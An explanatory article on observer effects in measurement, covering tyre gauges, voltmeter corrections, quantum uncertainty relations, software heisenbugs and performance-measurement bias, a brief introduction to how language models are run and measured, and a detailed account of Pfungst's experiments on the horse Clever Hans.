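# Observer effects in measurement, from Clever Hans to experiments on AI systems

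## What an observer effect is

An observer effect is a difference between what a system does when it is measured and what it would have done otherwise. The system can be a tyre, a horse, a household or a computer program. A gauge can disturb it even when no person is present. Physicists, psychologists, doctors, linguists and software engineers all encounter the problem, and often have their own names for it. Programmers, for example, use "heisenbug" for a fault that seems to vanish when someone tries to study it.

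Observer effects make it hard to know how something behaves when nobody is measuring it. William Labov, an American sociolinguist, described this problem in his own field as a paradox. Linguists want to find out how people talk when no one is systematically observing them, but they can only find out through systematic observation. A speaker who knows that a researcher will study the interview tends to speak more formally, so the tape records that speech instead of the everyday speech the linguist wanted to study.

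### Quantity, indicator and record

Philosophers disagree about how to define measurement and even about which things are measurable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*. Working scientists use an official definition from the third edition of the international vocabulary of the science of measurement (VIM3), published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.1 measurement* defines measurement as the process of obtaining by experiment a value that one can reasonably attribute to a quantity. A quantity is a property that comes in amounts, such as the pressure in a tyre, the number of steps a person walks in a day or (more debatably) skill at arithmetic.

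People read an indicator, the visible sign from which they infer the quantity, such as the height of a mercury column, the position of a pointer or a test score. The indicator and the quantity need not be of the same kind, as JCGM's *[VIM3] 4.1 indication* states. For example, a doctor uses the length of a mercury column to infer a temperature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this inference relies on assumptions about the object, the instrument, the surroundings and how someone calibrated the instrument. When a person or the instrument itself writes the indicator down, the result is a record.

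Measuring can spoil each of these separately. When a driver presses a gauge onto a tyre valve, some air escapes, and the quantity itself changes. Even a gauge that works perfectly then gives the tyre's new pressure, not the one it had a moment earlier. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.3 measurand* distinguishes the quantity someone intends to measure from the one the altered object presents, and requires a correction for the difference. People can change in the same way. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* (2021) cites evidence that wearing a pedometer makes people more active, particularly if they can read the step count.

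Clever Hans was a Berlin horse that seemed to answer sums by tapping a hoof but was reading his questioner's movements. The questioner's presence changed only the indicator, the number of taps, and not the horse's ability to do arithmetic. His taps can't be corrected the way the tyre reading can, because they carried no information about arithmetic.

An assistant counting the horse's taps may expect eight and write down eight when the horse gave seven. Strictly, this is a recording error and not an observer effect, because the horse did what he would have done anyway. It belongs in the same discussion because an experimenter's expectation can both mislead the animal and distort the count, and the notebook looks the same either way. A film of the hoof would expose the miscount, but it would still show any taps the horse made because he was misled. Nor would filming correct for the air that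 escapes when a gauge is pressed onto a tire.

It can be hard to tell whether a quantity has changed or only its indicator. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* also mentions randomised studies in which people who had filled in questionnaires about the consequences of illness reported more anxiety than people who had not. The questions may have made them anxious, or may only have changed how they described the anxiety they already had, and their reports alone cannot show which.

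### The missing comparison

Let Y stand for the indicator and E for an average over many cases, with the bar read as "given that". The observer effect is then

E[Y | measured] − E[Y | not measured]

A positive result means that measuring raises the indicator. Anyone can find the average under measurement by measuring, but the average without measurement consists of readings that nobody took.

The statistician Paul Holland described the general form of this problem in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). A unit u, which might be a person, a plot of land or a piece of laboratory equipment, can receive either a treatment t or a control c. The effect of the treatment on u is Y(u, t) − Y(u, c), the difference between its response after the treatment and its response after the control. Nobody can observe both responses, because a child who spends the year on a new arithmetic course, for example,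 cannot also spend it on the old one. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. An observer effect is the special case in which the treatment is "someone measures u" and the control is "nobody does".

Experimenters usually get around the problem in one of two ways, but both are less reliable when the treatment is measurement itself. One is to try the control and then the treatment on the same unit, as people do when they flick a light switch to see what it controls. This works if the response doesn't depend on when they try it and if the earlier trial, including its measurement, has no lasting effect on the unit. Holland calls the second assumption causal transience. An observer effect can violate it, as when checking a tyre's pressure lets out air and lowers the next reading. Similarly, *Research participation effects* (2014) warns that when studies question people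 repeatedly, an earlier round of questions can by itself bias what researchers infer from later data.

The alternative is to treat some units, leave others alone and compare the averages. The result then depends heavily on which units are measured. Suppose an inspector's visit raises a class's average exam mark by 5 points, and inspectors visit only weak classes, which would have averaged 50 without a visit. The visited classes average 55 and the others average 65, so the visits appear to lower marks by 10 points. If the effect is the same for every unit, Holland's algebra splits this difference into the true effect plus the difference that would have existed without any visits, here 5 + (50 − 65). Choosing the measured units at random removes the second term, because the two groups would then have done equally well on average without being measured.

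Even random assignment is not enough to estimate an observer effect. Doctors in a drug trial measure both groups, but in a trial of measurement the control group is by definition unmeasured, so researchers have to get its Y from another source. They can do this in three ways, each of which has a drawback.

One way to correct for an observer effect is to vary the strength of the observation and extrapolate to zero. Suppose three checks of a tyre in a row show 2.30, 2.28 and 2.26 bar. Each check seems to let out 0.02 bar, so the tyre was probably at about 2.32 before the first check, assuming the gauge shows the pressure left after the leak. The method relies on the effect shrinking smoothly as the observation weakens, which is reasonable for a leaking valve but not for a person who stiffens at the first sign of a camera. One camera may affect that person as much as five, and the readings would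 then show no trend even though all of them were wrong.

Researchers can also observe covertly, or use traces that people leave anyway. Social scientists have called such traces unobtrusive measures since the 1960s, and have looked for them in rubbish, graffiti and obituaries as well as in official statistics. Zwane, Zinman and colleagues (2011), in *Being surveyed can change later behavior and related parameter estimates*, combined this approach with random assignment. In five field studies, they randomly chose who would answer a survey about health or household finances. They then tracked everyone's later use of a related product through data that did not rely on self-reports, so they could compare people who had been surveyed with people who had not. In the three health studies, answering a survey increased the use of water-treatment products and the take-up of medical insurance. They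 found no effect on borrowing in the two studies of microlending (small loans, usually to poor borrowers), so researchers cannot assume in advance that a survey will change behavior.

Zwane and colleagues found a more serious problem in their health studies, where frequent surveys about diarrhoea biased the estimate of how much a cleaner water source helped. Trials usually assume that measurement shifts both groups by the same amount and so doesn't affect the comparison. If it shifts the treated group by m and the control group by n, the estimated benefit is wrong by m − n, and in this case the two shifts differed. Covert measurement can avoid influencing people, but it needs a suitable trace, such as an insurer's register of policies, and no such record exists of how people talk at breakfast. Secrecy also doesn't help when the disturbance is physical, since a tyre gauge lets out air whether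 or not anyone knows it is being used.

The remaining option is to go on measuring in every trial and change only what the observer or the subject knows. The comparison becomes

E[Y | measured, with knowledge] − E[Y | measured, without it]

and both averages are now within reach. The questioner knows the right answer in half the trials and not in the others, or the experimenter tells half the subjects that someone is watching. The comparison suits Hans well. Holland insists that the effect of a cause is always relative to some other cause, and for a horse that nobody questions there are no taps to compare. An ignorant questioner supplies a usable baseline. The price is that the result covers only the part of the observer effect that runs through the knowledge in question. If a stranger with a notebook unsettles every subject equally, that disturbance sits in both averages, and the subtraction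 removes it from view.

### How an observer gets in

An instrument can disturb what it measures, as a tyre gauge does by letting out a little air. A questioner can give the subject a cue, meaning unintended information about the expected answer or about being tested. An experimenter who expects a particular result can bring it about in the subject's behaviour or in the record, which is called an expectancy effect. Subjects may behave differently because they know someone is observing them, which psychologists call reactivity. Once results are public, people can use them to change what is measured next, as when a school drills its pupils on last year's exam paper.

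These five routes overlap in practice, since an experimenter's expectation often reaches the subject through a cue. They differ in what the subject must be able to do. An instrument can disturb even an inanimate object such as a tyre. A cue works only if the subject responds to it, though the subject need not understand what the cue is for. Reactivity requires a subject that can tell, in some sense, when it is being observed.

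### What a language model is

A generative model is a trained program that produces text, images or other media from an input, and a language model is the kind that produces text. In *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023) represent a generative model as a function M(x, r), where x is the input and r is a source of randomness. They also argue that such models are free of observer effects.

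A neural network computes the function using a large set of simple calculations governed by numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the network better at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. Further training, such as on examples of good answers, teaches the network to follow instructions. The weights then stay fixed, even as the model answers questions, until the developer trains it again. Unlike a person who has been interviewed, a language model doesn't remember the exchange unless the software around it saves the text and feeds it back in later.

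The software feeds the model a prompt, which is the model's whole input. It includes the user's question, any earlier conversation and often instructions from the developer that the user never sees. With the weights fixed, an experimenter can give one model two prompts that differ by a single sentence, such as one that mentions a test, and observe both responses on the same unit. An experimenter can't do this with Holland's schoolchild. A comparison is still missing, though, because people usually want to know how the model behaves in ordinary use, on prompts that no experimenter wrote, and a test prompt may differ from those in ways that nobody has noticed.

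While a neural network processes a prompt, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Holtzman and colleagues point out that anyone with the network's weights can save all of these numbers without affecting the computation. By contrast, no instrument can follow every neuron in a human brain. Anyone with the weights can also change a copy of them and rerun the experiment, leaving the original intact.

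The network calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The program usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers on different runs, so a single answer is weak evidence. Experimenters run a prompt many times, or run many prompts, and compare the averages, which are written as E in the formula above. They can instead have the program always take the most likely word. The output is then the same on every run, except for differences caused by small irregularities in some fast computations. Engineers can remove these irregularities, but the program then runs more slowly.

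Many recent models write a reasoning trace, in which they work through the problem, before they answer. The trace gives observers another indicator besides the answer. Like any indicator, it supports inferences about what is going on inside the model but does not prove them.

Researchers score and compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items. The score is the indicator, and the quantity is the ability the test's makers meant to measure, such as skill at arithmetic or reading comprehension. A gap between a model's scores on two similar benchmarks may be a sign of something odd, but as Holtzman and colleagues observe, researchers cannot tell from the scores alone which mechanism or shortcut produced the gap.

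## Instruments that disturb what they measure

A mercury thermometer takes heat from the liquid around it, and a voltmeter draws current from the circuit under test. Both instruments physically affect what they measure, and the effect is the same whatever result the user expects. These disturbances are the easiest to deal with, and engineers can sometimes remove them exactly.

### Correcting a voltmeter

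A battery or other voltage source has some internal resistance, R_s, and a voltmeter has a resistance of its own, R_m. When an engineer connects the two, a small current flows through both. Part of the voltage drops inside the source, and the meter shows only the rest:

V_read = V × R_m / (R_m + R_s)

Here V is the voltage with nothing attached. Suppose V is 10 volts and R_s is 100 kilohms (kΩ). A meter with a resistance of 1,000 kΩ reads 9.09 V, and a 100 kΩ meter reads 5 V. Like the tyre gauge, each meter correctly shows the disturbed value.

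The usual remedy is a meter with a very high resistance, which draws very little current. *Measurement Considerations*, by the instrument maker Keithley, says the meter's resistance must be at least 999 times that of the source to keep the error to 0.1% or less, or about 100 MΩ in this example. But the less current a meter draws, the more easily stray electrical noise swamps the measurement, as *Voltage measurement with automated correction for input impedance errors* (Moghissi and Yunovich, 2005) points out.

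The alternative is to accept the disturbance and calculate what it did. Turning the formula upside down gives

1/V_read = 1/V + (R_s/V) × (1/R_m)

so a graph of 1/V_read against 1/R_m is a straight line. A perfect meter would have infinite resistance and draw no current, which puts it at 1/R_m = 0, where the line meets the vertical axis. With resistance in megohms, the better meter gives the point (1, 0.11) and the worse one gives (10, 0.20). The line through them rises by 0.01 for each unit, so it meets the axis at 0.10, and V is 1/0.10, or 10 V. The engineer has found the undisturbed voltage from two disturbed readings, one of them wrong by half.

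Moghissi and Yunovich designed an instrument that does this automatically for buried pipelines. Pipeline operators pass a current through the metal to slow corrosion, and check that the current is strong enough by measuring the voltage between the pipe and an electrode in the soil. The soil's resistance ranges from a few hundred ohms to 500 kΩ, and operators want readings accurate to about a thousandth of a volt. The instrument takes readings at two or more known resistances and solves the equations for the true voltage.

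The method depends on having the right law. Fitting a straight line to the voltages themselves, instead of their reciprocals, would give 9.55 V from the same two readings. A third reading can check the formula, which predicts exactly 8 V on a 400 kΩ meter. The method also requires the circuit to recover between readings. It does so because the meter stops drawing current when the engineer disconnects it, whereas a tyre does not regain the air it loses to a pressure gauge.

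### Heisenberg's microscope

The voltmeter formula allows an engineer to make the disturbance as small as she likes. Quantum mechanics does set limits, although physicists still disagree about how to state them.

In 1927 the German physicist Werner Heisenberg imagined a microscope that uses gamma rays to find the position of an electron. Light cannot show detail much finer than its wavelength, λ, so a precise position requires a short wavelength. But a photon, a particle of light, has momentum h/λ, where h is Planck's constant, so a photon with a shorter wavelength kicks the electron harder as it bounces off. The error in position is about λ and the kick is about h/λ, so their product is about h at any wavelength. The kick varies unpredictably from one photon to the next, so the experimenter cannot subtract it.

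Textbooks usually express the uncertainty principle with a different formula, which the physicist Earle Kennard proved soon afterwards:

σ_x σ_p ≥ ħ/2

The symbol ħ is h divided by 2π, and σ_x and σ_p are the standard deviations, or spreads, of position and momentum. Kennard's formula describes how a particle has been prepared, and it holds even if no instrument disturbs the particle. If a source sent out many electrons in exactly the same state, physicists could measure the position of half of them and the momentum of the other half. As Busch, Lahti and Werner (2013) stress in *Proof of Heisenberg's error-disturbance relation*, no particle undergoes both measurements, so a position measurement cannot have disturbed any of the momentum readings. The readings would still scatter, and if the positions had a spread of a tenth of a nanometre, roughly the size of an atom, the speeds would have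 a spread of at least 580 kilometres per second.

Conlon, Shajilal and colleagues (2026) write in *100 ± Δt Years of Quantum Uncertainty* that Heisenberg gave no exact expression for the trade-off in his microscope, which left room for several readings. In *Heisenberg's original derivation of the uncertainty principle and its universally valid reformulations*, the physicist Masanao Ozawa (2015) traces the confusion between Heisenberg's limit and Kennard's to an assumption that most physicists once shared. They assumed that measuring a particle's position to within some error leaves the particle in a state whose spread is no larger than that error. Heisenberg's limit follows from Kennard's if this is true. Physicists gave up the assumption in the 1980s because many real measurements do not satisfy it. For example, a detector that counts a photon by absorbing it leaves no photon to measure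 again.

In 2003 Ozawa, in *Universally valid reformulation of the Heisenberg uncertainty principle on noise and disturbance*, derived a relation that does not need the assumption. Let ε be the error of the position measurement and η the disturbance to the momentum, each a root-mean-square average. Then

ε η + ε σ_p + σ_x η ≥ ħ/2

where the spreads are those before the measurement. Heisenberg's version keeps only the first term, so it rules out an exact measurement with a finite disturbance. Ozawa's allows one. If ε is zero, the last term alone has to reach ħ/2, and η can be tiny provided that the electron's position was spread widely enough to begin with. For finite spreads, error and disturbance still cannot both be zero.

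Erhart, Sponar and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental demonstration of a universally valid error-disturbance uncertainty relation in spin-measurements*, tested the general form of both relations on neutrons from a research reactor in Vienna. A neutron has a property called spin, and measuring it along any direction gives one of two results, +1 or −1. The experimenters measured spin along one axis and recorded how much this disturbed the spin along a perpendicular axis. Turning the first apparatus away from its proper axis increased the error and reduced the disturbance. With no turn, the error was close to zero and the disturbance about 1.41, and with a quarter turn these values swapped. Heisenberg's relation requires the product of error and disturbance to be at least 1 in these units, but it stayed below 1 at every angle, while Ozawa's sum stayed above 1.

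The experimenters faced the missing comparison that Holland described, because nobody can measure one neutron's spin along the second axis both with and without the first measurement. They got around this by preparing neutrons in four spin states and calculating error and disturbance from the counts for all four. The result needs careful interpretation because the disturbance to spin, unlike that to position or momentum, is limited by spin having only two possible values along an axis. The product of error and disturbance therefore has to fall to zero when the error does.

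Busch and colleagues accept Ozawa's mathematics but not his definitions. Ozawa calculates error and disturbance for a particular state, whereas they rate an instrument by its worst performance over all states, as a manufacturer might when promising a certain accuracy. They define disturbance as the difference between the momentum readings that follow a position measurement and the readings an ideal instrument would have given for particles prepared in the same way but not measured first. Like the earlier definition of an observer effect, this compares groups of cases, not one particle with itself. With these definitions, they prove that the product of error and disturbance is at least ħ/2 after all. The limit holds even if physicists use detailed knowledge of the instrument to correct the momentum afterwards, as an engineer would.

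The two sides have not settled the matter. Busch, Lahti and Werner (2014), in *Measurement Uncertainty*, say the contradiction is only apparent because each side defines "error" and "disturbance" differently. Ozawa had already argued in *Disproving Heisenberg's error-disturbance relation* (2013) that their proof fails for some models of position measurement. *Proof of Heisenberg's Error-Disturbance Relation for Individual Measurements* (2026) defends the original relation with another definition of error, based on the electron's position just after the measurement instead of just before.

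An instrument can disturb what it measures without a conscious observer. In the double-slit experiment, particles pass through two narrow openings and build up a striped pattern on a screen. If an experimenter shines enough light on the slits to reveal which one each particle went through, the stripes disappear. This happens whether or not anyone looks at the detector's output, because the light disturbs the particles. No experiment has shown that a mind makes any difference, though a few interpretations of quantum mechanics give observers a special role.

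### Programs that change under test

Programmers named the heisenbug after Heisenberg, although it involves a disturbance, not the spread of a prepared state. Engineers also use the term "probe effect", which comes from electronics, where attaching a test probe can make a faulty circuit work.

In software, measuring a program often disturbs it by changing its timing. Suppose one part of a program writes a customer's balance into memory while another part reads it. Occasionally the second part reads two microseconds too early and finds nothing. To find the fault, a programmer adds a line that writes a message to a log. Writing the message delays the read by 50 microseconds, by which time the balance has arrived, and the program works. When she deletes the line, the fault returns. A debugger, a tool for pausing a program and stepping through it, can hide the fault in the same way. The disappearance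 is at least a clue, since a fault that goes away when the program slows down probably has to do with timing.

Measurement can also change how fast a working program runs. In *Observer Effect and Measurement Bias in Performance Analysis*, Mytkowicz, Sweeney and colleagues (2008) added counters to standard test programs to record how often certain events occurred. In one program, perlbench, the counters increased the number of instructions executed by less than 1.8%, yet the program ran at 0.92 to 1.15 times its original speed, depending on which counters were present. Adding more counters did not reliably increase the disturbance, so the researchers concluded that they could not simply subtract the effect. They also had no undisturbed run for comparison, because timing a program is itself a measurement.

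The researchers had a similar problem with the counters built into the processor, which need hardly any extra instructions. The speed of a video-encoding program varied by up to 20 percentage points with the number of counters in use. They eventually traced this to their listing the counters in environment variables, which are text settings that the operating system loads into memory alongside a program. A longer list moved the program's data to different memory addresses, and a processor handles data at some addresses faster than at others. Padding the list to a fixed length removed the variation.

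Environment variables can have this effect even when they have nothing to do with measurement. In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) ran a tiny program that adds to three numbers in a loop, varying the amount of unused text in its environment. The running time often changed by about 33%, and once by almost 300%.

A compiler, which turns a programmer's code into instructions for the processor, usually offers several levels of optimisation. Mytkowicz and colleagues tested whether the level called O3 produces faster programs than O2. For perlbench, the answer depended on the order in which they joined the program's component files together, which should not matter. Over 33 orders, O3 ranged from 8% slower than O2 to 10% faster. For another program, changing the amount of unused text moved the result from 12% slower to 9% faster.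 They also looked through the papers from four leading conferences and found 88 with experiments. Those papers reported a median speed-up of 10%, small enough to be an accident of set-up, and none dealt adequately with the problem.

Strictly speaking, this is a bias and not an observer effect, because a program has to run in some environment whether or not anyone measures it. It becomes an observer effect when measuring changes the environment, as the list of counters did. To deal with the bias, the researchers ran perlbench in 484 set-ups, combining 22 file orders with 22 amounts of text, and found that O3 was faster by an average of 0.7%, give or take 0.3%. *Stabilizer*, a tool from the University of Massachusetts, goes further by repeatedly moving a program's code and data in memory while it runs. Across a whole suite of test programs, its developers could not distinguish the benefit of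 O3 from noise.

Averaging over set-ups does not remove the effect of a counter present in all of them. A simulated processor can avoid this effect by counting events without adding instructions to the program, much as a researcher can read a neural network's activations without disturbing them. But the simulator may not behave exactly like the real chip.

### Force and information

These corrections work poorly on animals and people, who respond to information as well as to force. The light reflected from a questioner's face carries far too little energy to lift a horse's hoof, but it affects when the horse's muscles start and stop. How strongly the horse responds depends on what it has learned about the signal, so extrapolating to zero disturbance is as unreliable as it is for a person who stiffens at the first camera. Each trial may also teach the horse something about the signal, so it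 doesn't reliably return to its earlier state between trials as a circuit does.

A few bytes of unused text can also have a disproportionately large effect, but programmers can average it away because the position of data in memory has no connection with the result they hope for. Averaging does not remove a questioner's cue, which is connected with the result the questioner hopes for. If ten questioners all know that the answer is eight, and all give some small sign at the eighth tap, the horse's average answer will be eight even if it cannot count. Adding more questioners who know the answer only makes the wrong conclusion look more secure, so the experimenter has to change what the questioners know.

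## Clever Hans and the cues of his questioners

In the autumn of 1904, psychologists in Berlin tested Clever Hans with questioners who did not know the answers. Oskar Pfungst conducted the experiments for the Psychological Institute of the University of Berlin and gave a detailed account of the case in *Clever Hans* (1911). Carl Stumpf, the institute's director, wrote the book's introduction.

### A horse at school

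Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher who taught him for about four years using primary school methods. Von Osten began by standing a wooden pin in front of the horse, saying "one" and guiding the horse's foot with his hand to make one tap. Then he set up two pins and counted to two. To teach addition, he covered three of five pins with a cloth and let Hans tap twice for the pins still in view. He then lifted the cloth, and after Hans tapped three more times, he said "and three". He rewarded Hans with bread and carrots.

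In 1904 Hans gave free performances at about noon each day in a courtyard in the north of Berlin. He tapped out numbers with his right forefoot, nodded for "yes" and shook his head for "no" or "zero". When someone asked him to add 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped 9 and then 10. He also gave the factors of 28, told the time, worked out dates and identified musical notes. He spelled words using a chart that gave each letter a row and a place in that row. Experienced teachers put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14.

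Trickery seemed unlikely because Hans also answered other people when von Osten was away. Schillings, a zoologist, came as a sceptic in July, got correct answers himself and was soon bringing new guests every day. Thousands of spectators, including professional trainers, failed to find a regular signal. Some zoologists concluded that the horse could think. Others credited his memory, and rival theories involved the owner's hat, the questioner's smell and rays from the human brain.

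### What the commission asked

On 11 and 12 September 1904, thirteen men examined Hans. They included the circus manager Paul Busch, a zoo director, a vet, a schoolteacher, two retired army officers and Stumpf. They wanted to know whether von Osten or Schillings was using tricks, by which they meant intentional signals or help. Different members watched von Osten's head, eyes and hands, while Busch watched his behaviour as a whole, and nobody saw a signal. Their report of 12 September said there were no tricks and also ruled out unintentional signs "of the kind which are at present familiar".

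Many readers took the commission's report to mean that Hans could think, a question the commission had not tried to answer. Its members had reasoned that Busch, a circus manager, would notice any signal that trainers normally use, whether or not the questioner meant to give it. An unfamiliar signal was still possible, and the report called for further investigation. Stumpf thought some kind of faint whisper more likely than a movement, because he could not believe that a horse would see something Busch had missed.

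The commission tried keeping the questioner ignorant of the answer. Someone else gave Hans a number while von Osten was out of the courtyard. Von Osten then came back and asked for a sum that used it. Hans got most of these sums wrong, but he often tapped the original number. Pfungst suspected that somebody who had heard the number was still thinking of it and gave it away, but he could not check this.

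Samhita and Gross (2013) write in *The “Clever Hans Phenomenon” revisited* that the German board of education set up the commission, which then studied Hans for a year and a half. Stumpf, a member, wrote that nobody had appointed the group. According to its records, the important meetings took place on those two days in September and lasted about four hours each.

### Trials with and without knowledge

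Stumpf, Pfungst and their colleague von Hornbostel worked with Hans about four times a week from 13 October to 29 November. They put up a canvas tent in the courtyard to shut out distractions. Because critics had accused von Osten and Schillings of cheating, the investigators wanted somebody else to ask most of the questions, but this was difficult because Hans ignored most people. He responded to about forty, but dependably only to von Osten and Schillings, until Pfungst befriended him and got equally good results.

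Pfungst called a test "procedure with knowledge" when the questioner knew the right answer and "procedure without knowledge" when nobody present did. A horse that could read or calculate should do equally well in both.

Other people had tried a few trials in which the questioner did not know the answer, and Hans had usually failed them. His admirers said that he could sense a questioner's ignorance, lost respect for the person and played about. He might also have been tired, or upset by something unusual. Pfungst therefore ran many trials, alternating those in which the questioner knew the answer with those in which he did not, since a tired horse would not recover on every second trial. In one series, von Osten asked Hans to read numbers from cards. Hans tapped 14 for an 8 when only he could see the card, and 8 when von Osten knew the number. Under the same two conditions, he tapped 8 and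 then 4 for a 4, 9 and then 7 for a 7, and 17 and then 10 for a 10.

| Task | Correct when the questioner knew | Correct when the questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a named word in a row of placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

To test Hans on sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans heard both. They then repeated each sum after telling each other the numbers. Hans was right 93.5% of the time when the questioners knew both numbers and 9.7% of the time when they didn't, so their knowledge raised his accuracy by about 84 percentage points. Pfungst attributed the three correct answers Hans gave without their knowing both numbers to chance.

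Pfungst made the same comparison within single words in one of the spelling tests. He knew the chart positions of only two letters, *a* and *s*, when he asked Hans to spell "Arm", "Rom" and "Hans". Hans got those two letters right and every other letter wrong. Pfungst then looked up the positions for three more words, and Hans tapped all 32 numbers they required without a mistake.

Alternating the trials does not rule out the idea that Hans despised ignorance, because the questioner's ignorance alternated too. But Pfungst also got wrong answers when he knew the right ones. He asked several times how many angles a hexagon has, concentrating on a different number each time. Hans tapped 6, then 2, then 27. If Hans had known the answer and only refused to give it to ignorant people, he should have tapped 6 every time.

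A calendar test showed that keeping only the questioner ignorant of the answer was not enough. Hans had to tap the day of the week for dates such as 12 November, and he was right in 4 of 14 trials. His keeper happened to be present and knew the days for those four dates, which were only a week or so away. When the investigators chose more distant dates, neither the keeper nor Hans could give the right day. Pfungst concluded that in trials without knowledge, nobody present should know the answer.

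### Blinders, large and small

Any help Hans was getting had to reach him through one of his senses. He answered Pfungst just as well when Pfungst did not put the question into words, even silently, so the help had to come while the horse was tapping. This contradicted von Osten's belief that Hans's hearing was sharp enough to pick up a question spoken only in the mind.

To test whether Hans relied on sight, the investigators fitted him with blinders 15 centimetres square. The questioner first stood where the horse could hear him but not see him, then stepped into view and asked again. Hans was right in 6% of the 35 trials in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 in which he could. He wore the blinders throughout, so discomfort cannot explain the difference. Because Hans strained to see the questioner, it was unclear in another 11 trials whether he had succeeded,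 and he was right in 18% of those.

Earlier tests had used smaller blinders, because von Osten thought the horse would not tolerate large ones. Pfungst reports 108 trials with them:

| Could Hans see the questioner? | Trials | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No | 25 | 24% |
| Yes | 44 | 82% |
| Undecided | 39 | 72% |

Hans's score in the undecided trials, 72%, was much closer to his score when he could see the questioner than to his score when he could not. If these trials were simply a mixture of the two kinds, he must have seen the questioner in about five out of six of them. Von Osten counted them all as trials in which Hans could not see. Counted that way, Hans was right in about 34 trials out of 64, or 53%, and did not seem to need his eyes. Schillings also got correct answers about half the time with the small blinders, and a Berlin newspaper reported that Hans could answer with blinders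 on.

Popular accounts sometimes confuse the trials in which Hans wore blinders with those in which the questioner did not know the answer. According to Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*, Hans was right 6% of the time when von Osten did not know the answer. In Pfungst's book, 6% is the score for trials in which the questioner knew the answer but Hans could not see the questioner. The trials without an informed questioner showed that Hans got his answers from people, and the blinder trials showed that he got them by sight.

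### The bow and the jerk

Pfungst found the signals by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten leaned forward very slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. At the right number, von Osten jerked his head slightly upward, and Hans drew his foot back. Von Osten then straightened up. If he stayed bent, Hans added a tap with his left foot, which spectators had taken for a show of confidence. Schillings and the other successful questioners made the same movements without knowing it, and so did Pfungst until he noticed them in von Osten.

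Pfungst thought the questioner grew tense as the count approached the expected number and relaxed when it got there, which made his head jerk. At least with larger numbers, the questioner had to keep track of the taps as well as know the answer. When Pfungst wanted 10 and counted the taps as "10, 10, 10", he lost track and Hans tapped 13. When he counted from 1 to 10, Hans stopped at 10.

The questioners' movements also explained some behaviour that seemed intelligent. Questioners leaned further forward when the answer was a large number, and the further they leaned, the faster Hans tapped, which made him seem to know that he had a long way to go. When Pfungst asked for 20 and bent lower after the tenth tap, Hans tapped the second ten faster than the first in 31 of 34 trials. Many of his mistakes looked like miscounting because they were out by one, but they happened because the questioner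 jerked slightly early or late.

When the questioner did not know the answer, the horse's mistakes depended on who was asking. Von Osten, who could stay tense for a long time, almost always got answers that were too high. Count zu Castell, whose concentration was weaker, got 2, 3 or 4 in 13 of 17 trials.

Hans's admirers were most impressed when he was right and the questioner was wrong. Pfungst found records of only seven such cases. In one, Pfungst had asked for 16 less 9 while wrongly expecting 5, and Hans tapped 7. Pfungst explained this as a late jerk that happened to come at the right answer. He gave the same explanation, with varying confidence, for three other cases, and said that the records of the remaining three were too poor to explain. His explanation is plausible, since a late jerk usually added one or two taps, but he devised it after the event. The trials in which the questioner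 did not know the answer are much better evidence.

### Which moved first?

Some people suspected that the questioner moved only after seeing the horse stop. To test this, two observers started their stopwatches on an agreed tap. One stopped his watch when the questioner's head jerked, and the other when the horse began to draw back his foot. When Schillings or Pfungst was the questioner, the jerk came first in at least 74% of the trials in every series, and in all of the trials in several series.

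The results for von Osten were weaker. Going by Pfungst's percentages, the jerk came first in 25 of the 51 trials in the observers' first series, and the horse seemed to stop first in 17. In their second series, the jerk came first in 37 of 59 trials and the horse seemed to stop first in 9. The rest were ties. Pfungst argued that the second series should count because the observers had practised by then. Von Osten's movements were the hardest to see, since they were tiny and he was constantly moving about. But the observers also expected a particular order, and Pfungst left out 13 trials, across all the questioners, in which Hans answered correctly and the observer saw no jerk.

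Over 127 measurements, the average gap between the jerk and the horse's response was 0.45 seconds. Pfungst subtracted 0.15 seconds for errors in the method, which gave the horse a probable reaction time of about 0.3 seconds.

Pfungst got better evidence than the stopwatch records by giving the signals deliberately, which showed that his movements were enough to control the horse. Hans began to tap whenever Pfungst stooped to write a note, even if nobody had asked a question. Lowering the head slightly was enough in 29 of 30 trials. When Pfungst asked for 13 but stayed bent until he had counted 20, Hans tapped 20. Hans also tapped 14 for the sum of 3 and 4, because Pfungst did not move until then. By choosing when to move, Pfungst could get any small number without error.

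Upward movements of the arms or the whole body also stopped the tapping, but sideways movements did not. Putting a hand into the pocket with the carrots did not stop it either, though one critic had been certain that this was the signal. Shouting hardly disturbed the horse as long as the person shouting kept still.

Questioners usually stood a quarter to half a metre away. In 70 trials at different distances, Hans responded accurately at up to 3.5 metres. Between 3.5 and 4 metres the number of correct responses dropped by 60 to 70%, and beyond 4.5 metres there were none. Von Osten did most of these trials himself, believing they tested the horse's hearing.

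Hans went in the direction his questioner was facing when he had to fetch a coloured cloth from a row, a test that Busch had told the commission left no room for a trick. He often chose wrongly, and in 73% of his 63 mistakes with von Osten he brought the cloth next to the right one, whatever its colour. Von Osten also called out when he saw the horse choosing wrongly, and Hans had learned to move on to the next cloth at each call. In 103 trials he was right 37% of the time without calls, and calls raised the total to 54%.

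### Bystanders and the chess story

In Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer's version of the story, Hans played chess by reading his audience. Pfungst's long list of Hans's feats includes naming playing cards but not playing chess, and his account of the experiments does not mention the game.

The audience had little influence on Hans's answers. Pfungst once asked him 21 problems without knowing the answers, while about twenty spectators did know them, and Hans got two right. In another test, Stumpf and Pfungst stood side by side and each thought of a different number. In all ten trials Hans tapped the one Pfungst had in mind. Hans attended to one person at a time, normally the questioner and always the one with more control over him.

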